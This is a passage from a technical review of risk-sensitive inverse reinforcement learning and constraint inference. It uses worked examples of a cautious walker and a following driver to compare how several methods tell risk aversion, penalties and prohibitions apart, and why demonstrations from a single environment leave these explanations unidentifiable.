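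Ranking the alternatives by the demonstrator's own risk measure would remove the false label on the slope but repair only part of the proof. The proof also relies on the rest of an optimal plan remaining optimal at every later step, which isn't always true of plans that minimise the CVaR of a total cost. The designer would also have to know the demonstrator's attitude to risk before looking for constraints.

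## Inferring a demonstrator's attitude to risk

Risk-sensitive IRL estimates a demonstrator's attitude to risk from recorded behaviour, so the designer doesn't have to choose one in advance. It assumes that the designer already knows the rules, and it attributes avoidance to caution, whereas constraint inference takes the attitude to risk as given and attributes avoidance to an unknown rule.

### Evidence that people are not risk-neutral

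Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked people to choose between two towers of cups to build with a robot arm. The stable tower never fell and earned 20 points. The unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. Most of the 50 people in an online study chose the stable tower. Ten others did the task in a laboratory, where they were encouraged to score as many points as possible, and built the stable tower in 75% of trials. Choosing it lowered their average score by only one point, so the result doesn't show how many points they would give up for certainty. The walker gives up a good deal more, accepting a penalty of 6 to avoid an average penalty of 4.

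In another study, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Stopping meant a late fee, and running a red light meant a $500 ticket. Most people stopped even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, although accelerating was better on average. Kwon and colleagues count this as risk aversion, but some participants may have thought of running a red light as forbidden. In separate trials where one option was much better on average, participants chose it 93% of the time. Accelerating was the much better option in the researchers' example of such a trial, which suggests that few participants treated stopping as an absolute rule.

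Kwon and colleagues fitted two models to these choices, a noisy risk-neutral one and cumulative prospect theory. The models did equally well when stopping was the better option, but prospect theory did much better when people were cautious. It measures each outcome $x$ as a gain or loss from a reference point:

$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{a} & \text{for gains}\\ -\lambda(-x)^{b} & \text{for losses.}\end{cases}$$

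It also distorts the probabilities. With the values the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported, $a$ and $b$ are 0.88, losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, and a 5% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 11%.

The prediction for the walker depends on the reference point. If every outcome counts as a loss from zero, the ledge scores −10.4 and the detour −10.9, so the walker takes the ledge. The extra weight on the fall makes the ledge less attractive, but the curve also makes a loss of 42 feel less than seven times as bad as a loss of 6. If the walker instead compares outcomes with the usual loss of 6, the detour scores 0 and the ledge about −3.2, so the walker takes the detour. Fitting prospect theory therefore requires knowing what the demonstrator regards as normal, as well as the rewards and probabilities.

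### A worst case over a set of probabilities

Majumdar and colleagues make fewer assumptions about the form of the attitude, requiring only that the demonstrator use some coherent risk measure. Such a measure must satisfy three axioms besides monotonicity. Adding a fixed cost to every outcome must add the same amount to the risk, doubling every cost must double the risk, and the risk of two uncertain costs together must never be more than the sum of their separate risks.

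A theorem from mathematical finance shows that every such measure is a worst-case average. For each one there is a set $\mathcal{P}$ of probability distributions, the risk envelope, such that

$$\rho(Z)=\max_{q\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{E}_q[Z].$$

The demonstrator is risk-neutral if the envelope contains only the true distribution, and considers only the worst outcome if it contains every possible distribution. For CVaR, the envelope contains every distribution that the adversary described earlier can produce by multiplying probabilities by up to $1/\alpha$.

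The ledge has only two outcomes, so the envelope is a range of slip probabilities. For CVaR over the worst tenth, the range is 0 to 0.5. If the top of the range is $\bar{q}$, the risk of the ledge is $2+40\bar{q}$, and the walker prefers the detour whenever $\bar{q}$ is above 0.1. Inferring the walker's attitude to risk therefore means finding $\bar{q}$.

The envelope can also represent doubt about the odds. Majumdar and colleagues illustrate this with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colors. People prefer to draw from the first urn whether red or black wins a prize. No single estimate of the unknown mixture explains both choices, but evaluating each bet under the worst of several possible mixtures does.

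### How each choice narrows the envelope

The learner starts with every possible distribution and removes those that don't fit the demonstrator's choices. Suppose the cost function is known, and let $g(x,u)$ list the cost of action $u$ in situation $x$ under each possible outcome. The expected cost under a distribution $v$ is then $g(x,u)^{\top}v$. If the demonstrator chose $u^*$ in situation $x^*$, the learner solves

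$$\tau'=\max_v\ g(x^*,u^*)^{\top}v\quad\text{subject to}\quad\nabla_u\,g(x^*,u^*)^{\top}v=0,$$

where $v$ must be a probability distribution. The condition on the gradient is the usual one for a minimum. It selects the distributions under which someone who simply averages could also have chosen $u^*$. (The full version allows for known limits on the controls.) At least one of these distributions has an expected cost equal to the risk of the demonstrator's choice, so that risk can't be more than $\tau'$. Every distribution in the true envelope must therefore satisfy

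$$g(x^*,u^*)^{\top}v\le\tau'.$$

This inequality restricts the distributions to a half-space, one side of a flat boundary, and the learner discards the rest. The objective and the conditions are all linear in $v$, so each choice requires only solving a linear program, which computers can do quickly.

In a simplified example, a driver follows another car at a distance of $u$ metres. If the car ahead keeps going, the cost is $u^2$, for falling behind. If it brakes, the cost is $(10-u)^2$, for being too close. A driver who minimises the expected cost under a braking probability $q$ will choose $u=10q$. Suppose the driver chooses $u=3$. Only $q=0.3$ satisfies the condition on the gradient, and it gives $\tau'=0.7\times 9+0.3\times 49=21$. The inequality becomes $9+40q\le 21$, so the learner removes every braking probability above 0.3.

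The cut limits how cautious the driver can be, but it doesn't explain why the driver is cautious. A driver who thinks the other car brakes 30% of the time and averages over all outcomes stays 3 metres back. So does a driver who knows the true figure is 10% and applies CVaR to the worst third of outcomes.

Very cautious choices lead the learner to rule out low braking probabilities. When the driver stays 7 metres back, the worse outcome is that the car ahead keeps going, and the inequality excludes every braking probability below 70%. If the true probability is 10%, the learner has excluded it. A driver whose envelope included 10% would not stay that far back, because 7 metres gives an average loss of 45 at that probability, while 5 metres gives a loss of 25 whatever happens. An envelope that excludes the true probabilities therefore suggests that the driver's choice reflects something other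 than risk aversion, such as a mistaken belief or a rule about following distance.

The learner can't restore a probability once it has removed it. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that if a demonstrator switched from risk-averse to risk-neutral halfway through, their method would still conclude that the demonstrator was risk-averse. In the simplified example, a driver who moves from 3 metres to 1 metre only lowers the upper limit to 0.1. But after the driver chooses 7 metres even once, the lower probabilities stay removed, however often the driver follows closely afterwards.

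The same reasoning applies to the walker, although the walker's choice isn't continuous. A single ledge crossing would rule out every slip probability above 0.1. A detour rules out none, because it costs 6 whether or not the ledge would have held. After a year of detours the envelope still includes a slip probability of 1, and the method predicts the behaviour of someone who considers only the worst outcome.

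### Separating costs from caution

The task is harder when the cost function is also unknown, because a detour could then reflect either a greater dread of the ditch or a higher perceived chance of falling. Majumdar and colleagues address this by separating the demonstrator's behaviour before and after each random event. In the "prepare" phase, the demonstrator doesn't yet know what will happen and moves to a position that allows a good recovery. In the "react" phase, the demonstrator responds to what happened. Nothing is uncertain in the react phase, so attitude to risk makes no difference and ordinary IRL can estimate the cost function. The learner then calculates how the demonstrator would have reacted to the events that didn't happen. This gives it the cost of each possible outcome, which it uses to estimate the envelope from the prepare phase.

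The design can separate a driver who dreads being too close from one who overweights the chance of braking. It can also distinguish some rules from caution. A driver following a rule that requires a minimum distance at all times will keep that distance after the uncertainty is over, whereas a cautious driver will move closer again. However, the design works only if the demonstrator sometimes experiences the outcomes that matter. The walker never falls into the ditch, so there are no recordings of how they react there.

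### Ten participants in a driving game

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method with ten people who used a joystick to follow another car in a simulated driving game. Every two seconds the car ahead chose one of five actions at random, with only a 2.5% chance of slowing down. The participants knew the five actions but not their probabilities, and a timer showed when the next one was due. After practising, each person played for two minutes. The first minute, with 30 random actions, provided training data for the learner, and the second provided 30 test periods.

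Some participants dropped back just before each new action and closed the gap afterwards, while others stayed close throughout. The timing is good evidence of caution, since a fixed rule about distance would have applied all the time. Majumdar and colleagues point out that without the timer, cautious participants might have kept a large but constant distance. That would have looked the same as following such a rule.

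The experiment doesn't completely isolate attitude to risk, because the instructions created part of the danger. The researchers told participants to follow the car ahead as closely as possible but warned of "significant penalties" for passing it. Some people may have treated passing as forbidden, and others as undesirable but allowed. The cost function penalized passing roughly in proportion to the distance, and someone who never passed provided little evidence about how steep that penalty should be.

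The risk-sensitive model predicted following distance better than a risk-neutral model for eight of the ten participants. It reduced the error from 9.1 to 6.7 for the most cautious one and from 5.7 to 3.9 for another, but two of the eight improvements were only 0.1. For participant 9, the error rose from 5.6 to 11.6. Averaged over all ten participants, the two models' errors were nearly equal, at 5.85 and 5.96. The method predicted some cautious drivers much better but was not reliably better for everyone.

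The learner had removed almost nothing from participant 9's envelope, so it predicted extreme caution. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that it may have needed more data. The walker example suggests why too little data would have this effect, since a method that begins with the worst case and removes possibilities will infer risk aversion when evidence is missing. Rare events add to the difficulty. With a 2.5% chance of the car ahead slowing down, a minute of driving has about a 47% chance of including no slowdown. The most cautious participant's envelope had the opposite problem. It consisted almost entirely of distributions in which the car ahead was likely to slow down, so it probably left out the true distribution.

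### Planning further ahead and allowing for mistakes

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extended this work and proved that, for single decisions with a known cost function, the learner's predictions eventually match the demonstrator's choices. The proof requires unlimited optimal demonstrations that cover the whole range of situations, and costs that are strictly convex in the action. It guarantees correct predictions within that range, but not that the learner has found the true risk envelope.

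Singh and colleagues also show how to separate probabilities from cost weights when both are unknown. The learner treats each product of a probability $v_j$ and a weight $c_h$ as one number. The probabilities add up to 1, so adding the products over all outcomes gives the weight $c_h$. The weights also add up to 1, so adding the products over all weights gives the probability $v_j$. This is exact only if the recovered products are correct, and the linear program doesn't require them to come from one set of probabilities and one set of weights. They therefore check whether different corners of the inferred set give similar weights. In a simulated example with 200 choices, the estimates clustered near the true weights.

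Their version for longer tasks allows the demonstrator to plan through several random events. It applies the risk measure at each stage:

$$\rho_0\big(Z_1+\rho_1(Z_2+\rho_2(Z_3+\dots))\big).$$

Here $Z_t$ is the cost of stage $t$, and each $\rho_t$ uses what the demonstrator will know by stage $t$. Someone who applies CVaR to the total cost may later want to change the plan. Assessing risk in stages avoids this inconsistency.

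With several stages, the learner can no longer work out exactly what the demonstrator would have done after each event that didn't happen, so Singh and colleagues switch to maximum likelihood. They fix the directions of the envelope's flat sides and let the learner move each side inwards or outwards. They calculate the probability of each choice with a version of the soft Bellman recursion that uses the risk measure in place of the average. They also limit the set of movements the demonstrator can choose from, to keep the calculation manageable. The method loses the earlier guarantees, but it allows for mistakes, so one strange choice doesn't permanently remove part of the envelope.

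Singh and colleagues tested the method with ten people in a more realistic simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The car ahead now braked 30% of the time, so each minute of data contained much more evidence about how people prepared for braking. They report that the method made better predictions than a risk-neutral model, especially when a collision was possible.

### Learning how much losses count

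Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, take the rewards as known and learn the shape of the demonstrator's response to gains and losses. Lazzati and Metelli apply a utility function to the total reward, but Ratliff and Mazumdar apply a value function $v$ at each step, to the difference between what happened and what the demonstrator expected. The value $Q(s,a)$ of an action is the number that makes the average response zero:

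$$\mathbb{E}\left[v\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big)\right]=0.$$

If $v$ is a straight line, $Q$ is the ordinary expected value. If losses count more than gains, $Q$ has to be lower for the two sides to balance.

For the walker, suppose each unit of loss counts $K$ times as much as a unit of gain. Let $c$ be the certain cost that the walker considers as bad as the ledge. A safe crossing is then a gain of $c-2$ and a fall is a loss of $42-c$, so

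$$0.95\,(c-2)=0.05\,K\,(42-c).$$

At $K=1$ the solution is the average cost, 4. At $K=2.25$ it is 6.2, just enough to make the walker choose the detour. This version omits the curvature in prospect theory, but it shows that a walker can avoid the ledge without an unusual dislike of losses.

The learner fits the parameters of $v$ by gradient descent to maximize the likelihood of the recorded choices. The standard prospect theory curve can be infinitely steep at the reference point, which causes numerical problems, so Ratliff and Mazumdar use a slightly shifted version with a finite slope.

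In one test, simulated agents crossed a grid where each move went as intended 93% of the time. The researchers generated 10,000 runs from an agent that followed prospect theory and fitted three value functions to them, two from versions of prospect theory and one exponential. On average across the grid, the learned probabilities of actions differed from the true ones by 0.015 with either prospect theory function and by 0.054 with the exponential function, which was the wrong model. But all three reproduced the agent's most likely route, so a learner can match the route while using the wrong model of risk.

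A second test used real travel times and prices from the ride-hailing company Uber to simulate passengers deciding whether to take a ride or wait for the price to fall. The learned policies were close to the true ones, but the passengers' choices were again simulated, so the experiments show only that the method can recover an attitude to risk that fits its assumptions. They don't show that it can do so for real people.

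A more flexible model of risk can also make learning harder. In the experiment in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, when the teachers maximised expected utility, the extra parameters of prospect theory needed data to fit but brought no benefit.

### Learning a distribution of rewards

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model the reward itself as variable, so the same action in the same state may be worth 2 one day and −5 the next. They try to recover the whole distribution of rewards.

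They compare the demonstrator with the learner using first-order stochastic dominance. Let $F_X(z)$ be the probability that a total reward $X$ is at most $z$. Then $X$ dominates $Y$ if

$$F_X(z)\le F_Y(z)\quad\text{for every }z.$$

Everyone who prefers more reward to less would then rank $X$ at least as high as $Y$, whatever their attitude to risk. The reward learner tries to make the demonstrator's total reward dominate the learner's. It measures how far short it falls by

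$$L=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left[F_{\text{demo}}(z)-F_\pi(z)\right]^{+}dz,$$

where the superscript means that negative differences count as zero.

Neither the ledge nor the detour dominates the other, because the ledge is usually better but the detour avoids the worst outcome. If the demonstrator takes the detour and the learner takes the ledge, the two distributions differ in the learner's favour by 0.95 over a range of 4 units, so $L=3.8$. The reverse comparison gives 1.8. These values differ by 2, which is the difference in average cost between the ledge and the detour.

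The learner repeats three steps. It estimates the distribution of total reward for its current policy, changes the policy to improve a chosen risk measure, and changes the reward distribution to reduce $L$ while staying close to a prior. The risk measure belongs to the family of distortion risk measures, which are weighted averages of quantiles:

$$M(X)=\int_0^1 F_X^{-1}(v)\,d\tilde{\xi}(v).$$

The function $\tilde{\xi}$ sets the weight of each quantile. Equal weights give the average. CVaR puts all the weight on the worst outcomes, and Wu and colleagues use it with the worst 5% in their main experiments.

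This choice largely determines how the learner explains the detour. With the true costs and CVaR at 5%, the learner rates the ledge at −42 and takes the detour, as the demonstrator does. The distributions match, so $L$ is zero and the rewards need no correction. A learner that averages takes the ledge, so $L$ is 3.8 and the learner has to change the rewards. The method therefore accounts for a cautious demonstrator without inferring how cautious they are. Wu and colleagues leave learning the risk measure to future work.

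The first test used a 5-by-5 grid with a reliable goal and a goal whose reward had a mean and a variance of 1. A risk-averse agent gave ten demonstrations and chose the reliable goal in nine. The method located both goals and correctly inferred that the unreliable one had a high variance. A Bayesian method that matched only average rewards did not detect the variance.

The second test used 159 recorded sequences of mice moving freely around an arena. The recordings divided behaviour into units such as grooming and sniffing, and included levels of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Training didn't use the dopamine data. The average rewards the method inferred correlated with average dopamine levels at around 0.3, and its reward distributions resembled the dopamine distributions more closely than those from Bayesian IRL did. The best version assumed skewed rewards, a choice Wu and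 colleagues based on earlier findings about dopamine in rodents. These results support their model of variable rewards, but don't test whether they chose the right attitude to risk for the mice.

The third test most resembles the ledge example. Three simulated robots had a 10% chance of a large penalty whenever they moved too fast or tilted too far. The demonstrators were programs trained with CVaR to be cautious. From ten demonstrations, the method scored 3,469 on the running robot, compared with 3,540 for the demonstrator and 2,828 for a method that copied actions. Results also depended on the risk measure. In a separate comparison on the same robot, averaging over the worst 5% of outcomes gave a score of 3,540, while averaging over the worst 90% gave 2,851 and varied much more between runs. A strongly risk-seeking measure gave only 445.

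Wu and colleagues say that the method finds a reward distribution compatible with the demonstrations, but not necessarily the true one. The prior and the risk measure partly determine which distribution it finds.

### A ban that looks like extreme caution

None of these methods includes an unknown prohibition as a possible explanation. If the walker is risk-neutral and stays off the ledge only because of a fence, the learner still has to attribute the detours to an attitude to risk, a cost or a distribution of rewards.

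The result becomes more absurd as the forbidden path becomes safer. The table shows the least extreme explanation under which the detour is preferable. A fall adds 40 to the cost, except in the last column, where the learner may change that number.

| True chance of a slip | CVaR averages over at most the worst | Losses count at least | Or a fall costs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% of outcomes | 2.1 times as much as gains | 80 |
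| 1% | 10% | 11 times | 400 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 111 times | 4,000 |
| One in a million | 0.001% | about 111,000 times | 4 million |

The estimate in the first row describes an ordinary cautious person, so the fit would not reveal the error. The estimate in the last row describes someone too averse to risk to live a normal life. A researcher who gets an estimate that extreme should suspect that the demonstrator is following a rule, but only if the demonstrator takes comparable risks elsewhere.

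The learner may also infer more caution than the table requires, because an obedient walker takes the detour every time. Under the usual model of noisy choices, a year of daily detours is about 44 billion times as likely if the walker averages over the worst 10% of outcomes as it is if the walker averages over the worst 30%. Both settings favour the detour, but the 30% setting predicts an occasional ledge crossing. A fence prevents all crossings, and the learner attributes this perfect record to stronger caution.

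The simplified driver shows the same error with a continuous choice. Suppose the other car brakes 10% of the time and a risk-neutral driver would like to follow at 1 metre, but a rule requires at least 3. The learner observes a distance of 3 metres and allows braking probabilities up to 0.3. If the learner is given the rule, it still predicts a distance of 3 metres for this risk-neutral driver. The driver's choice is then compatible with any braking probability from 0 to 0.3, and the method keeps them all and plans for the worst.

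If the forbidden ledge is perfectly safe, no coherent risk measure can explain the detour, since a guaranteed cost of 2 always has a risk of 2. A learner that can change the cost function will add at least 4 to the ledge's cost. The distributional method can instead model the ledge's reward as a normal distribution with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 2. The average over the worst 5% is then about −6.1, slightly worse than the detour, so the method can represent the ban as variability in the ledge's reward, even though that reward never varies.

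## What demonstrations in a single environment cannot settle

Most of the methods described so far look for either a rule or an attitude to risk. Suppose a learner considers both explanations for a walker's detour around a ledge. Either a ban closes the ledge, or no rule applies and the walker is cautious, ranking paths by the worst tenth of their outcomes. The detour is certain under the ban and has a probability of 0.9999999 under caution. Each detour therefore favours the ban by a factor of about 1.0000001, so it would take about 17,000 years of daily crossings to double the odds in favour of the ban.

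Even this tiny difference exists only because the model includes a small chance that a cautious walker makes a mistake. Without mistakes, the factor is exactly 1, so a learner that starts out favouring a ban by ten to one will still favour it by ten to one after a year of detours. Researchers call this partial identifiability, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well, however much data there is.

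More demonstrations help only if the two explanations predict noticeably different behaviour. Suppose the alternative to a ban is the risk-neutral walker with an extra penalty of 100 for a fall, and the learner knows how often this walker makes mistakes. Each detour then favours the ban by a factor of 1.37, so one detour leaves the question open, but a month's 23 detours settle it by favouring the ban by a factor of more than 1,000. If the penalty is 1,000 instead, the two explanations are again practically tied, and a month of detours is no better than one.

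In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) separate the statistical task of estimating a demonstrator's policy from the problem of working out which rewards could have produced it. More recordings improve the estimate of the policy, but more than one reward may fit that policy even if the learner knows it perfectly.

Some researchers therefore estimate the whole set of possible explanations. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how many samples a learner needs before its estimated set is close to the true one. More samples make the estimate more accurate but don't reduce the set to a single explanation. The usual alternative is to pick one explanation by convention. Liu and colleagues illustrate three forbidden regions that fit the same demonstrations,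 and describe the common practice of choosing the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour. This gives a definite answer, but the preference for small constraints comes from the designer.

### Different rewards behind the same choices

Cao and colleagues trace the problem to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function from optimal behaviour. Perfectly consistent behaviour reveals very little about the reward, because it shows which action is best but not by how much. If every action earned the same reward, any behaviour would be optimal.

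Noisy choices reveal more, since a demonstrator who takes the worse of two actions 12% of the time shows roughly how close they are. Cao and colleagues work out exactly what remains unknown for a risk-neutral demonstrator who follows the causal model. At a temperature of 1, every reward that fits the policy $\pi$ has the form

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

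The function $v$ can assign any number to each state. For each choice of $v$, exactly one reward fits the policy, and $v$ is the demonstrator's value function under that reward. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only $k-1$ independent probabilities in each state because they must add up to 1. This leaves $n$ numbers undetermined, one for each state.

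In practice, the learner can't tell whether a demonstrator likes an action for its own sake or for where it leads. Take a risk-neutral walker who makes mistakes and uses the ledge on 88% of crossings. The learner knows that the detour costs 6 but doesn't know the cost of walking along the ledge or of falling. These four possibilities predict the same behaviour at the usual 5% chance of a slip:

| Cost of walking the ledge | Extra cost of a fall | Detour probability, 5% slips | Detour probability, 10% slips |
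|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.119 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 60 | 0.119 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 80 | 0.119 | 0.881 |

The last column shows why a second environment helps. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same demonstrator in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines the reward up to an added constant, which has no effect on choices. Amin and Singh had earlier proposed using several environments to reduce the ambiguity. These results apply to a demonstrator who maximises expected reward and has no unknown rules to follow, which may not be true of the walker who never takes the ledge.

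### A utility function for risk, separate from the reward

Lazzati and Metelli ask the corresponding question about attitudes to risk. In their model, a reward $r$ describes the task and a utility function $U$ describes how the demonstrator feels about risk. The demonstrator follows a policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[U\left(\sum_{t=1}^{H}r(s_t,a_t)\right)\right],$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. Each step earns between 0 and 1, so the total is between 0 and $H$. The utility function must be continuous and strictly increasing, and setting $U(0)=0$ and $U(H)=H$ fixes its scale. A straight line describes a risk-neutral demonstrator. A concave function, which gets flatter as the total increases, describes risk aversion, and a convex one describes risk seeking.

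Because $U$ applies to the total, the best action can depend on how much the demonstrator has already earned. In one of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, a person chooses between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to gamble if they have already earned €1,000 in the task, and to take the €50 if they have earned nothing, because the gamble then puts a much larger share of the total at risk.

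Another of their examples shows what a demonstrator loses by ignoring past earnings. A coin toss first decides whether the person gets 1 or 0. The person then chooses between a certain 0.5 and a 65% chance of 1. With the utility function in the example, every policy that ignores the coin toss has an expected utility of 2.6. Gambling after a win and playing safe after a loss gives about 3.0. (The paper states a difference of 0.5, but its numbers give about 0.4.)

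In the causal model, each choice depends on the current state, which for this kind of demonstrator has to include the running total of reward. Adding the total can make the number of states grow exponentially with the number of steps, so Lazzati and Metelli round rewards to a grid. If the total is left out, a walker who takes the ledge only after an easy morning will appear inconsistent.

To see whether people behave this way, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a small five-step task with monetary rewards. The participants knew all the probabilities and gave an answer for each combination of state, step and money earned so far. Ten of the 15 chose differently depending on how much they had already earned.

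That is good evidence against assuming that past reward never matters, though 15 lab members describing what they would do is a small and unusual sample. It is weaker evidence for this model, because someone who wants to reach a target sum, or who treats winnings as free money, would also respond to past earnings. The other five participants don't count against the model, because a linear or exponential utility function gives the same choices whatever the person has already earned.

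### The utilities that fit the walker's detours

Even if the model is right and the learner knows the reward, demonstrations in a single environment are usually consistent with many utility functions. Lazzati and Metelli use the term "feasible set" for all the utility functions under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal.

On the slope, this set is easy to find. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change any choice, so let a total cost of 2 have a utility of 1 and a total cost of 42 have a utility of 0. The detour costs 6. Call its utility $w$. The ledge has an expected utility of

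$$0.95\times 1+0.05\times 0=0.95,$$

so the walker prefers the detour whenever $w$ is above 0.95. A risk-neutral walker would have $w=0.9$, so the detours do rule out risk neutrality. Beyond that, they show only that $w$ is somewhere between 0.95 and 1. They provide no information about how much the walker would mind a cost of 22, except that it must be worse than 6 and better than 42.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that this ambiguity can matter when the transition probabilities change (Proposition 4.1) or the rewards change (Proposition 4.2). In each case, two utility functions can both explain the original behaviour but have no optimal policy in common in the new environment. In the proof for rewards, the two functions differ only at a total reward of 1, to which one assigns a utility of 0.9 and the other 0.8.

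The walker shows the same thing with three ordinary risk-averse utility functions:

| Utility of a cost of 6 | Utility of a cost of 22 | Original slope | Slips fall to 3% | A fall adds 20, not 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.80 | detour | ledge | ledge |
| 0.98 | 0.80 | detour | detour | ledge |
| 0.98 | 0.55 | detour | detour | detour |

Propositions 4.3 and 4.4 show that the problem also affects imitation and evaluation. A robot might try to imitate a person by maximising a utility function it has inferred, but Proposition 4.3 gives a case where a policy can be arbitrarily close to optimal under one compatible function and at least 1 unit short of optimal under another. A robot could also use the inferred function to judge how good the person would consider some other behaviour, but by Proposition 4.4, two compatible functions can differ by 1 unit in the value they give the same policy.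 In a two-step task, where utilities run from 0 to 2, that would be half the scale. To imitate the person in the original environment, the robot can simply copy their actions without inferring a utility function.

When transitions are deterministic, the utility function doesn't affect the best policy (Proposition 3.2), so the feasible set contains either every utility function or none. If the ledge never gave way, every utility function would be compatible with a walker taking it, and none with a walker avoiding it.

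### What every environment together would reveal

Proposition 4.5 covers the best case, in which a learner knows all the deterministic optimal policies of the same demonstrator for every possible starting state, set of transition probabilities and reward. If there are at least three states, two actions and two steps, exactly one utility function fits these policies.

The slope suggests how this works. If the chance of a slip varies across crossings, the walker switches from the ledge to the detour at some value. A switch at 3% means that $w$ is 0.97. Repeating this with detours that cost 10, 20 or 30 gives the utility of each of those costs. No researcher can observe every environment, so the proposition describes a limit, and it doesn't show which few environments would be most useful.

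Lazzati and Metelli also provide two algorithms for a finite number of environments. One checks whether a proposed utility function is compatible with the recordings. It estimates how much expected utility the demonstrator lost in each environment compared with the best policy, and accepts the function if the total loss is below a threshold. For the walker, a risk-neutral function gives a loss of 0.05, and any function with $w$ above 0.95 gives a loss of zero. The other algorithm starts with a guess at the utility function and adjusts it to reduce the total loss.

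The second algorithm learned much faster from the participants' answers when its step size was very large. For one participant, the best step size was 100. The researchers suggest that so many functions fit the behaviour in a single environment that the algorithm doesn't need to make precise adjustments. In simulations with several environments, far smaller steps could work best, because fewer functions fit the behaviour.

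All of these results assume that the reward is known, and Proposition 4.5 depends heavily on this. Suppose the walker switches at a 4% chance of a slip, which makes $w$ 0.96. A risk-neutral walker who finds the detour pleasant, so that its penalty is only 3.6, would also switch at 4%, because $2+0.04\times 40=3.6$. The two walkers would behave identically at every other chance of a slip too. The learner therefore can't tell by varying the danger whether the walker dislikes risk or likes the detour, unless it already knows the walker's penalty for the detour.

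Lazzati and Metelli distinguish learning the utility from a known reward, learning the reward from a known utility, and learning both. They consider the last problem the most interesting and the hardest, and leave it to future work. The methods of Majumdar et al. and Singh et al. estimate both, but only in the more restricted prepare-and-react setting. Prohibitions would add a third unknown, which the model of reward and utility doesn't include.

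### When a constraint and a penalty describe the same behaviour

A learner that has ruled out risk aversion still has to decide whether a rule excludes the ledge or the demonstrator attaches an extra cost to it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give conditions under which the two are equivalent within one environment. Suppose a demonstrator maximises reward while keeping the average of a safety cost $c$ within a budget. There is then a number $\xi\ge 0$ such that a demonstrator with no budget and the reward

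$$r(s,a)-\xi\,c(s,a)$$

behaves in exactly the same way.

The result requires that at least one policy satisfy the constraint with room to spare, and that the objective include something, such as a bonus for causal entropy, that makes the best policy unique. The slope shows why the second condition matters. A risk-neutral walker with a budget of 0.01 falls per crossing takes the ledge one time in five. An extra penalty of 40 per fall makes the ledge and the detour equally good on average, so taking the ledge one time in five is optimal, but so is taking it every time. With a smaller penalty the walker always takes the ledge, and with a larger one it never does. No penalty alone therefore singles out the one-in-five pattern, but with the entropy bonus, a penalty of about 68 per fall makes the noisy walker take the ledge on 20% of crossings.

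A complete ban violates the condition that some policy must have room to spare below the limit, because no policy can use the ledge fewer than zero times. Under the noisy model, a finite penalty can only approximate a ban, though an added penalty of 20 units on the ledge already reduces crossings to about one in 66 million.

A constraint also hides how much the demonstrator values what it restricts. In an example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, one of two actions is worth 2 units more than the other, but a constraint limits its use to 75% of the time. Without the limit, the noisy demonstrator would choose it 88% of the time. From the observed 75%, ordinary IRL infers that the action is worth only 1.1 units more. A learner that accounts for the limit can conclude only that the action is worth at least 1.1 units more, because a demonstrator who valued it at 100 units more would also choose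 it 75% of the time.

They prove that such gaps are general. Whenever a constraint actually limits the demonstrator, the compatible rewards include more than the family that Cao and colleagues describe. To predict behaviour reliably under slightly different transition probabilities and any choice of budget, a learner has to know the reward up to a constant. If the reward is unrestricted, one environment with more than one state is never enough for this. A designer can get a single answer by building the reward from a limited set of features that can't reproduce either the safety cost or the free function $v$, but has to know in advance that the real reward has this form.

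### The argument over learning a penalty first

The equivalence suggests a simpler way to infer constraints. Existing methods repeatedly adjust a policy, a cost function and a multiplier that sets the cost's weight. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the multiplier is unnecessary if the learner can scale its cost function by any positive number. A cost of 1 with a multiplier of 5 has the same effect as a cost of 5, so the learner can learn the scale along with the cost. The problem then becomes ordinary IRL with part of the reward already known. Like the argument about rescaling a budget, this one doesn't apply exactly to networks whose outputs are limited to between 0 and 1.

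Hugessen and colleagues tested the simpler method on five simulated robots. With several practical changes to stabilise training, it collected more reward before the first violation than the 2021 method and usually violated the constraint in fewer runs. Hugessen and colleagues don't conclude that IRL is always better, because the results varied a lot between training runs and the two methods trained their policies with different algorithms. Still, the tests show that a penalty can reproduce safe behaviour at least as well as an explicit constraint in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

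Researchers disagree about whether a learned penalty works as well in a new environment. Hugessen and colleagues say that nothing is lost, while Yue and colleagues argue that the penalty may fail to keep a robot safe there. The two groups are largely describing different procedures. Hugessen and colleagues would impose the learned cost function as a constraint in the new environment, with a new multiplier. Yue and colleagues analyse a robot that keeps the original penalty at its original size, which a larger reward can outweigh.

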